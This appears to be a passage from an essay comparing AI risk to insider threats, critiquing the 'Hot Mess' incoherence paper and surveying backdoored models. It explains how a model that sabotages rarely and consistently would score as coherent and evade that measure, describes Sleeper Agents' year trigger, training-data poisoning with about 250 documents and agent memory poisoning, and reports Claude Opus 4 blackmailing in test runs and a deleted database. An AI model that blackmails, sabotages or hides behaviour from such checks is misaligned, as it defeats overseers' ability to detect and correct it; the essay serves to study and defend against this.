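RobertM's LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the paper's measure of incoherence has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. A model that almost never errs would count as highly incoherent if its few errors were scattered, however competently it pursued its goals. He also thinks that the results on model size are mixed at best, and that the paper excludes by assumption models that deceive on purpose.

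One of the researchers conceded that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they measured and that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligent AI. But in a reply under RobertM's post, a researcher defended the result on task length as extremely robust. He also argued that a deceptive schemer fits the measure well, because consistently bringing about an outcome nobody wanted counts as bias.

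That answer works only for a schemer that acts almost every time. When a task has only two outcomes, good and bad, the squared-error version of the measure equals the share of runs that went well. If a share *w* of runs goes badly, the squared bias is 2*w*² and the variance is 2*w*(1 − *w*), so variance makes up 1 − *w* of the error. Claude Opus 4's blackmail, which occurred in 96 percent of runs, would therefore score only 4 percent. But a model that sabotaged one run in ten, always in the same way, would score 90 percent, like the last model in the table. A careful human saboteur also acts rarely. So a model with a high score could still have a hidden goal, and researchers would have to check whether its rare failures had something in common.

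*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* questions the result on task length. A long chain of reasoning may justify more of the possible answers than a short one can. If so, the answers from long attempts would vary more because of the questions, whatever model was answering. This would weaken conclusions about the models, though a deployer would still see more erratic results on longer work. The models also date from 2025, and most of the tasks had answers the researchers could check automatically, so they resemble few of the ways an employee can betray an employer.

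### An insider compromised before hiring

A model could also resemble an insider who already works for someone else when hired, like the North Korean IT workers in Verizon's report. An outsider could make a model behave this way by planting documents in its training text or altering its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The model would then behave normally until it met a trigger, such as a particular phrase or date.

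In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behavior survived standard safety training. Training the models on examples meant to provoke the bad behavior taught them to recognize the trigger more precisely, which hid the problem. In 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents planted in the training data were enough to make models of very different sizes produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. Gibberish is much less dangerous than hidden sabotage, but an attacker might need surprisingly little text.

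This template is attractive because much of what a deployed model will do wrong is already possible on its first day. Martin and Mercer report that most known human insiders turned against the organization after joining it, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. A deployed model's weights usually stay the same from day to day, so it doesn't grow bitter over the years as an employee might. Checks before deployment therefore matter more for models than for people, but they aren't sufficient, because many agents now keep a memory between sessions that outsiders can corrupt. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes an attack that planted false memories through ordinary queries in 98.2 percent of attempts.

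This template requires an outsider, but investigators found none behind SaaStr's deleted database or the Hugging Face attack. A company that looked for one in such a case would check its suppliers and data sources and might never examine its own training. The template is still useful for the response, because with or without an outsider, the fault lies in the model and every copy has it. A deployer would have to withdraw the model, and could do that much faster if it already had a replacement from another developer.

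Better inspection methods would help whether the fault was planted or accidental. A follow-up to *Sleeper Agents* found that a simple statistical test of the models' internal activity could detect, almost perfectly, when a model was about to misbehave. But the researchers had planted that behavior themselves, and a goal that arises by accident may not be as easy to detect.
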